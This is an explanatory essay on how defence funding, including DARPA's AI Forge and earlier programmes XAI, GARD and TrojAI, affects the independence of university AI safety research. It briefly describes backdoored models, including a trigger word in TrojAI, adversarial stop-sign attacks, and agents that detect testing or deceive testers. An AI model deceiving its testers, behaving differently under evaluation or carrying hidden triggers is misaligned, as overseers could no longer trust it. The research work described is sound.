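# University defence partnerships and the independence of academic AI safety research

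## What independence means, and how defence money reaches a university

Academic AI safety research is university work on making artificial intelligence systems understandable, reliable and controllable, and on measuring whether they are. This measurement is usually called evaluation, and it involves testing a system to find out what it can do, how it fails and whether it is fit for a stated use. Armed forces have an interest in both kinds of work and fund some of it. In 2026 more than a hundred US universities answered a call for such research from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder and the sponsor of a safety programme called AI Forge. In Britain, 35 universities joined a defence alliance.

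In *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, Pyati traces the Pentagon's support for university AI research back to the 1950s. She counts it among the sources that sustained Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, whose work on neural networks in the 1980s underlies today's AI systems. None of them was trying to solve a battlefield problem. Pyati writes for the Association of American Universities, whose members receive the money, but the history is still a good argument for defence funding, because the scientists followed their curiosity and published what they found. That argument applies only to this kind of arrangement, though, and universities can also take defence money on very different terms.

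Funding terms matter in safety research because most of the people who rely on a result did not pay for it and cannot easily repeat it. If a tester reports a failure, anyone with access to the model can run the same input to check. A report that no dangerous behaviour was found is harder to confirm, because readers have to trust both that the search was thorough and that the testers would have published any failures. Suppose a laboratory runs ten tests and the system passes six. If the sponsor can withhold the four failures, readers see six passes and cannot tell this laboratory from one that ran only six tests and saw no failures. They would be right to discount the six passes even if the sponsor has never withheld anything, because they cannot know that.

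### Four tests

For a research group with a sponsor (the body that pays and sets the terms), independence comes down to four things:

- Freedom to choose the question. A group fails this test if it wants to study why a model misleads its users and the sponsor will pay only to make the model faster.
- Freedom to choose who takes part. A group fails if its best-qualified doctoral student cannot join because of her passport.
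- Freedom to publish. A group fails if the sponsor can strike the error rate out of its paper.
- Credibility with people outside the partnership. A group fails if a foreign regulator reads its sound and complete paper and sets it aside because the system's main customer paid for it.

A contract will usually show who may join and who controls publication, but it shows much less about how research questions are chosen, because sponsors rarely need to forbid a question to influence the choice. Rohde (2026), in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, argues that security agencies change the direction of whole fields because researchers fit their questions to the available money. Cold War defence patrons called the habit of presenting ordinary research as militarily relevant "painting projects blue". A contract also doesn't show a group's credibility, which depends on other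 people's judgement and can be lost even if the group keeps every formal freedom.

### The forms a tie can take

The loosest arrangement is a grant to one professor. She writes a proposal, and the sponsor influences the work mostly by accepting or rejecting it. A consortium joins several universities, often with companies, under a common agreement. Members may gain shared data or equipment, but may also be bound by restrictions that somebody else negotiated.

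A university-run defence laboratory is a much larger commitment. US practice has two main kinds. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* describes an FFRDC as an independent, not-for-profit organisation that meets a special long-term research or analytic need which neither the government nor other private bodies could meet as effectively. A university or a non-profit corporation runs it under a long-term government contract. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs Lincoln Laboratory on this basis and Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute; the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* lists both among the centres that work primarily as research laboratories. (The Department of War is the name the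 Department of Defense has used since September 2025.)

The other kind, the University Affiliated Research Center (UARC), is always part of a university. The Department of Defense's *Engagement Guide* (2013) defines a UARC as a center that receives on average more than $6 million a year in sole-source funds, meaning contracts the Pentagon awards without competition. It must also provide an essential engineering, research or development capability, maintain a long-term strategic relationship with the department, and be formally designated by it. There were 13 UARCs in 2013, including the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins. Their work ranges from basic research to upgrading weapons already in service.

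The guide calls these centres independent. They have no shareholders, must avoid conflicts of interest, and generally may not compete with industry for development or production work, so they can advise the Pentagon on a contractor's product without trying to sell their own. The guide also describes them as "answerable only to their DoD customers". Their independence from contractors is useful to the Pentagon, but it offers little reassurance to someone who distrusts the Pentagon itself. Rohde's account of their origins is harsher. In her reading, such laboratories let the Cold War government draw scientists into military work while keeping up an appearance of intellectual autonomy. She quotes the physicist Henry Smyth of the Atomic Energy Commission, who said they gave the government "secrecy, and big groups of scientists who will take orders".

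Universities also build facilities jointly with defence bodies. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, plan a $1.25 billion computing centre. Rohde reports that 85% of the floor space will go to Los Alamos. The university is exposed here as much through its own money and name as through anything a sponsor pays it. A partnership with an arms company may involve no government contract. The company's restrictions are then commercial, such as trade secrets and patents, and the university has to bargain over them without a public policy to support its position.

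### How US rules sort research

That public policy dates from the late Cold War. The Reagan administration worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, and some officials wanted controls on what universities published. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a good deal of technology had leaked but that open university research had contributed little to the loss. The administration accepted this finding in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

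The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It contrasts this with proprietary research and with industrial development, design, production and product utilization, whose owners ordinarily restrict the results. AI evaluation does not fit entirely into either category. Developing a new test method is clearly research, but testing a particular product for a customer about to deploy it looks much more like product utilization.

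Under a federal directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research must remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must decide whether to do so before making the award. It must also review existing grants periodically, so it can still classify work after the award. If the work is not classified, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", an exception that allows Congress to add limits. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics greeted the directive with relief, but it also identified a loophole in the wording.

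NSDD-189 is still in use four decades later: defence contracts cite it, and the Department of War's *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) uses its definition of fundamental research. But Congress and the Pentagon now restrict who may take part in that research. Under the matrix, defence money may not support fundamental research done with any institution on a set of prohibited lists, many of them aimed at Chinese companies and universities, unless an official grants a waiver. Officials also screen a project's key personnel. If someone who co-authored with a professor in the past five years is affiliated with a listed institution, the project needs what the matrix calls mitigation, though co-authorship alone is not a reason to refuse the money. So a project can be fully fundamental, with nobody able to veto its papers, while its researchers are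 still not entirely free to choose their collaborators.

Controlled unclassified information falls between unrestricted and classified information. It is material that the government holds, or that someone else holds or creates on the government's behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Its holder may not release it freely. In AI research, the most likely kind is technical information with a military or space application, which includes data sets and source code. Classified research is the most restricted category, and only people with a government security clearance may see it.

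### How a project loses its fundamental status

A project can leave the open category more easily than many researchers expect, often because of a single contract clause. The most common is pre-publication review, which gives a sponsor the right to see, delay, edit or block a paper before it appears. The research remains fundamental if the sponsor only asks for a month to check a draft for its own confidential data or to file a patent. A right to approve or refuse publication is more serious because the researchers are no longer free to share their results. A clause that limits the project to US citizens raises the same problem.

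Export controls restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, explains that fundamental research on campus is exempt from them. A project can lose that exemption once the university, or sometimes just the professor in a side letter, accepts the restriction. US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the university must then check whether the project's data and software are on a control list. If they are, it may need a licence before a foreign student can open the files. Plenty of AI research is not on any control list, and in those cases the practical loss may be small. But the university still has to check, and a department with many foreign doctoral students has a strong reason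 to keep them off the project instead.

Defence procurement contracts can impose this kind of restriction through a standard clause, number 252.204-7000 in the Pentagon's contracting rules (the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or DFARS). Under the clause, *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a contractor may release unclassified information about any part of the contract or any related programme only if the contracting officer, who signs for the government, has approved the release in writing, if the information is already public, or if the officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research and involves no controlled defence information. A request for approval must reach the officer at least ten business days before the proposed release, but the clause sets no deadline for the officer's reply and lists no grounds for refusal. Contractors must impose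 a similar requirement on their subcontractors, who submit their requests through the main contractor. A university working under an arms company may therefore have to send its request through that company.

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memorandum rewriting parts of the procurement rules, keeps the clause and its reference to NSDD-189. Officers are to use the clause when a contractor will handle or produce unclassified information that may be sensitive and unsuitable for release. They may declare all or a specified part of a contract fundamental research, but they must do so when the project enters the statement of work, either before the award or in a later modification. A professor can therefore ask for the declaration more easily at that stage than when her paper is ready. Grants fall outside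 these rules, which is one reason the legal form of a tie matters as much as its size.

### One study under three regimes

Interpretability is the branch of AI safety research that tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings. In a hypothetical interpretability study, a professor and two doctoral students, one American and one Indian, investigate why an image classifier mistakes civilian trucks for military ones. They find that the error occurs because the model responds more to the desert behind the truck than to the truck itself.

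In the fundamental version, the team uses a public model and public photographs. Both students take part. The Pentagon screens the professor before the award and would object to a partner at a listed Chinese university. A programme manager may receive the draft as a courtesy but cannot stop its publication. The team publishes the paper with its method, code and error rates, and a sceptic in another country can rerun the study in an afternoon.

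If the US Army supplies a classifier trained on its own drone footage, which it has marked as controlled, the contracting officer can no longer call the work fundamental research. The university has to keep the files on computers that meet a federal security standard. The July memorandum suspended the next phase of a certification scheme for such systems but left the standard in force. The university's export office also has to find out whether the Indian student needs a licence, and the professor may well give the place to someone else because of a deadline. The draft paper goes to the contracting officer. A likely outcome is a paper that demonstrates the method on public photographs and leaves out how often the Army's model is wrong.

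In the classified version, the classifier belongs to a targeting system and its weaknesses are secret. The team may need a clearance even to learn the research question, because the Pentagon can put part of a call for proposals in an annex that only cleared applicants receive. Clearances go to US citizens, with rare exceptions, so the Indian student cannot join. The American student can join once investigators have vetted him, if the university allows classified work on campus, but he may be unable to use any of the work in his thesis. Security officials read the draft. Cleared officials get the full report, and the public gets a bare summary or nothing.

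The closed versions have the advantage of examining a model that soldiers might use, while the open study examines a stand-in. Withholding the exact background that fools a targeting system also makes it harder for an enemy to fool it. And an army that learns its classifier is relying on the sand can withdraw it, which improves safety whether or not anyone else hears about it. But an outsider who wants to know if the Army's classifier is fit for use has only a paper about a method in the controlled case, and little more than the Army's assurance in the classified case.

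## AI Forge: a US defence programme that funds AI safety research at universities

AI Forge is a research programme that DARPA runs jointly with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds basic science at US universities. It funds university teams for up to a year to work on three problems: explaining how AI systems behave, keeping them under human direction, and protecting them from attack. DARPA describes the work as fundamental research, so an AI Forge project should look much like the open version of the truck study. But the professor would have to fit her question to a list that DARPA publishes, and her Indian student would need approval before taking part.

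### How the programme began

The programme's mandate comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that DARPA lead work on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to withstand deliberate attack). DARPA was to collaborate with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Before the plan appeared, the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, had similarly called for NSF and the White House science office to name AI assurance and security as research priorities. DARPA and IARPA, its counterpart in the intelligence agencies, had already funded research on explaining and securing AI.

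In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop to decide what the new programme should study. Eight frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced general-purpose models, sent representatives, and more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies sent their chief AI officers. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), written by the programme's manager at DARPA, also lists NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, as participants. Neither Marge nor DARPA lists any university researchers.

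DARPA's *AI Forge*, published on 1 June 2026, sets out 15 research challenges and is the main guide for teams that want to apply. On the same day, DARPA sent US universities a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), and gave them three weeks to describe their abilities in no more than eight pages. Each university could send only one response, which a provost, vice president for research or equivalent had to authorise, and DARPA refused to review submissions from individual professors. At the University of Colorado Boulder, the research office's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) asked researchers to summarise their achievements in 250 words by 16 June, but the office did not promise to include them in the university's response.

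Besides asking about scientific expertise, DARPA required universities to state whether they could support classified research and work with controlled unclassified information, and to describe their partnerships with defence contractors. They also had to say whether they had ever signed a subcontract containing government terms within 30 days of selection. Those that hadn't were to name the terms that slowed them down, and DARPA gave "publication restrictions" as an example. DARPA also told universities it would show their responses to advisers from outside government, including national security representatives of frontier AI companies. A company in the forum could therefore learn which researchers at a university work on a problem it cares about.

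Nearly 130 responses arrived. Responding committed a university to nothing and put it on a list of institutions interested in future funding, so the number suggests that few research offices wanted to rule themselves out more than it supports DARPA's generous reading. The agency's programme page presents the responses as confirmation of an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme.

### What the programme asks researchers to study

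The 15 challenges are divided equally among three areas. The first is what DARPA calls operational interpretability, meaning explanations that suit a particular user's job and help military personnel anticipate failures and oversee the system. In one challenge, a system fails only after a long series of interactions, and researchers must find the cause without access to the model's internals. In another, they must work out how to check an AI system's scientific results when the system has more knowledge than the people examining it.

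DARPA defines control as techniques for building AI systems that reliably carry out human intent. Its stated aim is to produce strong evidence that today's models stay within set bounds, and to prepare for keeping human control over more capable ones. One challenge is evaluation. DARPA writes that today's benchmarks do not credibly predict how an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) will perform in the real world, partly because a capable agent can learn to recognise that it is being tested. DARPA wants tests that deliberately disrupt the agent's surroundings and estimate the risk of rare, catastrophic failures as well as average performance.

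The third area, adversarial robustness, deals with threats from enemies, including secretly corrupted training data, hostile AI systems that probe for weaknesses thousands of times a second, and the takeover of some agents in a group. DARPA also wants benchmarks credible enough to support decisions on certifying and deploying a system.

Much of this would be familiar to a safety researcher with no interest in defence. DARPA's concerns include models that learn goals their developers did not intend, agents that deceive their testers, and explanations that read well but misdescribe what the model did. A civilian agency could have published several of the challenges with few changes other than replacing the word "mission".

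The list is also temporary. DARPA promised in its June announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), to revisit the challenges every six months, and it has already replaced the first set. As of late November 2026, the programme's home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, lists nine challenges for the second cycle. (GovSignals operates the programme's online platform.) The list includes a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers how to verify difficult AI results and how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission. A new challenge in the control area concerns AI systems that carry out research and development on their own.

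### From abstract to award

Universities enter the programme by joining a forum whose members also include the AI companies and government agencies. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how projects are then chosen and run. Riverside Research, which administers the forum, sends members a call for proposals. Each team submits a five-page abstract on one challenge, and Riverside passes the abstracts to the programme's governing council, which DARPA leads and NSF co-leads. The council invites some teams to present their projects at a Pitch Day, in person or by video, and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Each project runs for 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

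Marge's diagram of the forum also shows two advisory boards, a scientific one made up of the frontier AI companies and a national security one. None of the programme's public documents explains how much weight the council gives to the companies' advice. GovSignals mentions a technical review of the abstracts but no panel of outside academics. Of the 13 government sponsors it lists, 11 are military or intelligence bodies, including US Cyber Command and US Special Operations Command. The other two are NSF and CAISI.

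Universities can join the forum without winning a project. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* explains that they can enrol without holding a federal contract. In late August 2026 GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The members included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Harvard and the military academy at West Point, but not Stanford or Princeton. By the end of August the first cycle had closed to applicants. On 25 November the home page still listed no awards and still carried a notice that the next schedule would appear on 23 October. DARPA and NSF do not appear to have announced any winners elsewhere, so none of the 129 universities can yet be described as an AI Forge award holder. Most will probably never be one, because DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year, and even ten would leave more than nine in ten members without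 a project.

### Money, people and licences

The June request for information mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first cycle capped each budget at $1.5 million, including overhead. A university that charges 50% overhead on direct costs would have $1 million left for research. This money can cover faculty and postdoctoral salaries, student stipends and tuition, travel and subcontractors. Teams also estimate how much computing power and how many model credits (prepaid use of a company's model) they need, and the programme supplies these through the cloud in addition to the budget. It sets no fixed limit on computing for each project, but the estimate has to be realistic.

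A university may submit only one abstract per cycle, with a letter of endorsement from its administration. If it submits two, the reviewers read the first one that meets the rules and ignore the other. A university with a dozen suitable groups must therefore choose one before DARPA sees any of their ideas. The other groups can still join a team led by another university, since this does not count towards their own university's limit.

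Each project has one principal investigator, who must spend at least 20% of her time on it, or about ten weeks over the year, and any number of co-investigators. All of them must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign nationals can still do important work, and GovSignals gives the example of a technical lead on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers. But all foreign participants, including permanent residents, must file a statement justifying their involvement, complete a separate government form and upload two identification documents. They need approval before taking part in the pitch phase. Changes to the team after the award also need approval.

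National laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs may not take part. This keeps out Lincoln Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory, which have much more experience of defence contracts than an ordinary computer science department. So the money goes to academic researchers, most of whom have a career interest in publishing.

The programme expects teams to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, either Apache 2.0, which it prefers, or an equivalent that the government approves. DARPA told universities that were unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond. Permissive licences let anybody use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose, so a civilian hospital, an arms company or a foreign army could adopt a monitoring tool built with AI Forge money. A researcher who is happy to make military AI safer but does not want her code used in a weapon cannot write that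 condition into a permissive licence.

### What the public terms leave open about publication

The signs are mostly good for researchers' freedom to publish their findings, which is a separate matter from the licence on their code. The official listing for the request for information, DARPA (2026), describes the programme as "university-led, fundamental AI research". Applicants who need approval for foreign team members must enter "Fundamental Research" as the classification level of the Pitch Day visit. GovSignals tells applicants that all proposed work must satisfy the programme's fundamental research requirements. If the contracts keep to these terms, researchers will be free to publish.

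However, the contracts matter most, and they do not appear to be public. GovSignals refers applicants to an Opportunity Notice for some of the rules, but neither the notice nor a sample subcontract is publicly available. Nobody outside the forum can check whether the subcontract contains a publication clause, or what such a clause would allow DARPA to do.

A winning university becomes a subcontractor of Riverside Research. If Riverside's own agreement with DARPA includes the Pentagon's standard disclosure clause, the university will need to get approval for each paper through Riverside, unless the contracting officer has declared the project fundamental research. DARPA may well intend to make that declaration for every AI Forge project, but a professor should still ask to see it before her university signs, because a description on a website does not bind the contracting officer.

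Data could cause problems even when everyone wants an open project. Marge lists "operationally-relevant data" among the resources in the forum, along with model credits and computing power. Such data would make the research more realistic, but if an agency marks it as controlled, the team is in the same position as the researchers who received the Army's drone footage. Public or synthetic data would avoid this problem but make the research somewhat less realistic.

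### AI Forge under the four tests

Researchers in AI Forge have some freedom to choose their questions. They design their own work, and challenges such as "How can we scale and operationalize recent advances in causal interpretability" are broad enough to allow many different projects. But researchers must choose from a list of challenges that companies and security agencies agreed before the universities had any formal part in the programme, and then persuade their administration to use its single entry on them.

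Some challenges also assume an answer that a safety researcher might dispute. Continual learning, in which an AI system keeps learning from new data while in use, lets the system adapt quickly but also gives an enemy a way to corrupt it over time. In the first cycle, DARPA asked researchers to secure such systems and stated in advance that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A team could win money to reduce those risks, but would have had to look elsewhere for funding to study whether they were too high for any use in war. DARPA did state its assumption openly, which makes it easier for others to fund that study.

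The rules on participation are a clearer departure from independence. An experienced professor from Canada on an H-1B visa can lead a project's technical work but cannot be its principal investigator or present it on Pitch Day, which only investigators may do. Doctoral students from abroad need DARPA's approval, and the harm to them depends on how DARPA handles it. If it approves almost everyone within a week, the burden is a few hours of paperwork. If approvals take months or DARPA refuses without giving reasons, professors will stop putting foreign students on their teams. The criteria are not public, and no projects are under way, so there is no record to judge by. The requirement also fits poorly with the fundamental research label, which limits on foreign participation can put at risk.

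On publication, AI Forge has promised the right thing and has yet to show the contract.

The hardest results to make credible will be reassuring ones, such as a report that a monitoring tool caught every dangerous action in its tests. Besides having the usual doubts, a sceptic abroad would want to know whether the company that supplied the model had any say in the tests. Releasing the full set of tests with the tool would partly address these concerns.

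A foreign government would have a further reason for caution. CAISI, the programme's partner on standards, is now called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the centre's duties. The centre also works to ensure US dominance of international standards. This doesn't make a benchmark from AI Forge wrong, but a European regulator deciding whether to adopt it would know that one of the programme's partners has the job of resisting regulations like hers. She would have good reason to repeat the work with her own team.

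### The case for joining

DARPA mainly argues that the programme pays for work nobody else will fund. It reasons that companies concentrate on what sells, and so neglect problems that arise only when lives depend on a system or an enemy is trying to break it. Marge writes in his slides that "The market will not solve this organically". The argument rests on a claim about incentives, and DARPA gives no figures for what companies or other funders spend on the 15 challenges. It is convincing for the narrower problems, such as stopping an agent from leaking data between classification levels, but weaker for interpretability and for resistance to attack in general, because commercial customers will pay for solutions to those. For example, a bank that lets an AI agent move money also needs to know why the agent did something and whether a criminal can manipulate it.

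Access to models and computing power is a more practical attraction. Few university groups can afford to run large experiments on the most advanced systems. Marge argues in DARPA's announcement that some research needs both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work, a combination that companies and universities would each find difficult alone. For a group that tests how models behave, generous credits could be worth more than the salary money. Interpretability researchers would gain less from them. Credits typically let a user send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but the first challenge on DARPA's list is to identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision. To study those mechanisms, a team needs the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The published terms do not guarantee access to any company's weights. A team could use the programme's cloud computing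 to study a model with public weights, but that model would be a substitute for the systems that the companies sell.

The open licences are a strong argument for the programme. Many company-funded projects end with tools that only the company can use. If AI Forge works as DARPA describes, a university in another country could run a new test for deceptive behaviour on its own models and publish the results without needing permission. However, a permissive licence gives rights only to people who have a copy. It does not require a team to post its code publicly or write up failed experiments, and DARPA originally said that intellectual property would be shared "among AI Forge forum participants". The argument therefore holds only if the code is posted on a public website as well as shared in the forum.

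Many safety researchers will care most about reaching the people who use these systems. Armed forces are adopting AI whether academics help or not. A paper on agents that hide their mistakes may never reach an officer who is about to rely on one, whereas AI Forge ends each project with a demonstration to the government bodies that fund it. Marge's plan for the forum also includes prototypes and "transition targets", meaning places where the military could use the work. NSF assistant director Erwin Gianchandani gives a related reason for his agency's involvement, saying he expects progress from linking companies' advances and university talent with intelligence agencies' practical needs. This argument holds only if demonstrations lead to adoption and users accept a safety tool even when it slows them down. AI Forge cannot yet offer an example of either.

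### The case against joining

One objection to AI Forge, which its own documents support, concerns the role of the companies. They helped to define the challenges, sit on the advisory board and supply models. On its programme page, DARPA also offers them a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". Verification here means checking whether an AI system is fit to use, and these companies build most of the systems that would be checked. They have useful knowledge to contribute, but also an obvious interest in tests their own systems can pass. This could matter even if they act in good faith, because they might steer the discussion towards failures they already know how to fix.

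How serious this is depends on facts that DARPA has not made public. The governing council, a government body, makes the final selection. If the companies only offer technical advice, a team could still win money for a study that embarrasses one of them. If a company can withdraw model credits from a project it dislikes, or ask for changes to a test, the problem is much worse. Applicants could reasonably ask DARPA to publish a rule that no company may vet research on its own products.

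Another problem is that projects last only 12 months, and DARPA will revise its challenges at least once in that time. This schedule suits a group that already has a promising method and wants to try it on larger models. It is a poor fit for a doctoral student, whose thesis takes several years, and for questions such as whether a system's behaviour drifts over a long deployment. Teams can apply again, but DARPA has said it will accept revised ideas only when they match the new cycle's challenges. A professor who needs continuous funding will be tempted to adjust her topic every six months, a milder form of the Cold War habit of painting projects blue. DARPA would answer that the field itself changes in months, and that a five-year grant on a 2026 model could be obsolete before it was half finished. Both concerns are fair, and they are reasons to use AI Forge alongside long grants rather than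 in place of them.

The deepest disagreement is over what "reliable" means. For DARPA, a controllable system is one that does what its operator intends. Three of the 15 challenges specify that protection must preserve, or at least not degrade, "mission effectiveness" or "mission performance". An army has good reason to want this, since soldiers will switch off a safeguard that makes their equipment useless. But the people targeted in a mission also have an interest in how the system behaves. An AI agent that picks out suspects from phone records might follow its instructions perfectly, keep a full log and resist every attack, and still send soldiers to the wrong houses because its instructions were bad. It would be a success by most of the programme's measures. None of the 15 driving questions is about whether a task should be given to an AI system at all.

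This objection is stronger against some projects than others. A method for finding which part of a network caused an error works the same way on a hospital's model as on an army's, and helps both. But whoever writes a benchmark has to decide what counts as a failure. If it counts missed targets but not civilians wrongly identified as targets, a system can earn a high score even if it endangers civilians. A safety researcher who joins to build benchmarks should therefore insist on choosing which failures to count and on publishing the results for each one.

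At the first cycle's cap, ten projects would cost $15 million, which is too little for AI Forge to redirect the whole field through its awards. It may have more influence through the teams that lose. If dozens of universities each choose one group to write an abstract, those groups will spend weeks reframing their research in the terms of the challenge report, and some will use those terms in their next proposal to a different funder. A group with an established research plan can apply with little harm, but a young professor who has no plan yet, and whose dean has just endorsed her for the university's only place, will find it harder to ignore the report's list afterwards.

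## Earlier defence programmes on explaining and securing AI

AI Forge has no results yet, but DARPA and IARPA have already funded and completed similar programmes. DARPA ran an explainable AI programme, XAI, from 2017 to 2021, and in 2019 launched GARD, on defences against deceptive inputs. IARPA's TrojAI programme looked for backdoors hidden inside AI models. University researchers worked on all three, and the resulting papers, code and failures are better evidence about openness than a promise on a programme's website. Neither agency appears to have published a total cost for any of the three. The closest thing to a figure is Intel's description of its four-year GARD project with the Georgia Institute of Technology as "multimillion-dollar".

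### XAI: explanations for analysts and operators

Many of the most accurate machine-learning systems of the 2010s produced answers without reasons that a person could follow. DARPA asked for systems that users could understand, manage and "appropriately trust" in its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Appropriate trust includes distrust, since an intelligence analyst also needs to know when to ignore an algorithm's recommendation.

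DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable AI (XAI) systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Universities led seven of the eleven: Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Texas A&M, Rutgers and the University of Texas at Dallas. Companies and research institutes led the other four, each with university partners. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report by Gunning, who managed the programme, and Aha, also lists partners at universities in Amsterdam, Edinburgh, Toronto, Guelph and Delhi. So the XAI programme allowed researchers working abroad to take part, whereas AI Forge accepts only US citizens and permanent residents as investigators.

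DARPA set two problem areas, each matching a branch of machine learning to a military need. One was picking out events of interest from video, images and text, as intelligence analysts do, and the other was controlling autonomous systems. For the first 18 months, the teams proposed their own test problems within these areas, and most chose civilian ones. Berkeley and Oregon State used the video game StarCraft II, and the Dallas team recognised activities in cooking videos. A team led by the Palo Alto Research Center worked on a simulated drone and planned to try its explanations on drone operators. For the second phase, the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the programme, would set common problems with the teams' help.

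The evaluation plan compared how people did a task under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial explanations, with no explanations, and with a conventional system that could not produce them. Researchers measured whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do next, and made better decisions, so an explanation that users liked could still fail. Some of the published results were disappointing. Oregon State researchers compared four ways of explaining an AI agent's choices and reported that none was clearly the best. They also wrote openly that explainable AI had rarely helped users form a coherent picture of a system.

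Under XAI, DARPA offered procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and more flexible deals called "other transactions", but no grants. Some universities may therefore have signed contracts containing the Pentagon's disclosure clause, but the teams still made research public. Less than two years into the programme, Gunning and Aha cited recent papers from at least six of the eleven teams. DARPA also required the teams to hand over their source code and strongly encouraged open-source terms. The resulting public website, XAITK, has a searchable collection of the teams' tools, which are free to use under licences that the contributors chose. An early DARPA programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had described the planned toolkit as something to develop further for "defense or commercial applications".

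### GARD: defences against deceptive inputs

An attacker can make a model misread an input by altering it slightly. When it launched GARD, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign with small visual changes. Any driver would still recognise the sign, but a self-driving car's software took it for a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences worked against particular attacks that their designers already knew about, and DARPA wanted a new generation that would protect models more broadly. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, attackers at the time needed less and less knowledge of the systems they attacked.

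Georgia Tech took part in DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme under Intel, their team's prime contractor. ExecutiveGov also lists the University of Chicago as a participant, alongside Google Research, IBM, the defence contractor Two Six Technologies and MITRE, a non-profit that runs government research centres. GARD's call for proposals allowed grants as well as contracts, so at least some participants could have avoided the procurement rules on disclosure altogether.

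The programme's tools are public. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see if it still works. Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library that began outside GARD as a way for academics to share their work. GARD then developed it further. The teams also used a public benchmark of physical patches, printed patterns that confuse a model when they appear in a photograph.

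Bruce Draper, who managed GARD at this stage, defended the policy in remarks reported by MeriTalk. He compared the field with cryptography, where researchers had found that technology improves "if you are open to letting people take a run at things". The hosts of Open Source Initiative's podcast *Episode 6* introduced him as a computer science professor at Colorado State University as well as a DARPA manager, so he had an academic's reasons for this view. His argument would also appeal to an army, which may discover a defence's weakness in battle if no outsider has tried to break it.

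GARD's results are harder to assess than its tools. DARPA planned to wind the project down in the 2024 fiscal year. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, told DefenseScoop (2024) that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department. But even the best available defence can fail often, and GARD's goal, as its full name indicates, was to guarantee robustness. DARPA does not appear to have published a final report explaining how close the programme came to that goal. Outsiders can test a published defence against attacks in Armory, but they have no comparable way to judge the programme as a whole.

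### TrojAI: backdoors that survive testing

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, and then it does what the attacker wants. One test model in IARPA's TrojAI programme answered questions about a text, but whenever the trigger word "playfully" appeared, it gave that word as the answer. An intelligence agency that downloads a model cannot see how its makers trained it, so IARPA wanted tools that could inspect the finished model. The programme started in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to cover removing trojans as well as finding them.

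*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is a much fuller account than DARPA has given of GARD. People from IARPA, the research teams and the laboratories that tested the teams' work wrote this final report, which runs to about 400 pages. Researchers from seven universities contributed, including Purdue, Indiana, Boston University and the University of California, San Diego. They belonged to four teams named after ARM, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute. None of these is a university, so some academics probably worked as subcontractors and may have needed a company's help to get a paper approved. If so, this did not prevent them from publishing, as the report lists 127 papers.

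The list shows that the researchers had considerable freedom. Several papers explain how to attack a model, including one on planting a backdoor in software that reads patients' health records, and a more cautious sponsor might have held these back. Others have little to do with trojans, such as a study of uncertainty in Gaussian processes, a statistical method, so IARPA evidently didn't confine the researchers to its own problem. However, it may have paid for only a small part of some of this work, because academics often credit one paper to several funders.

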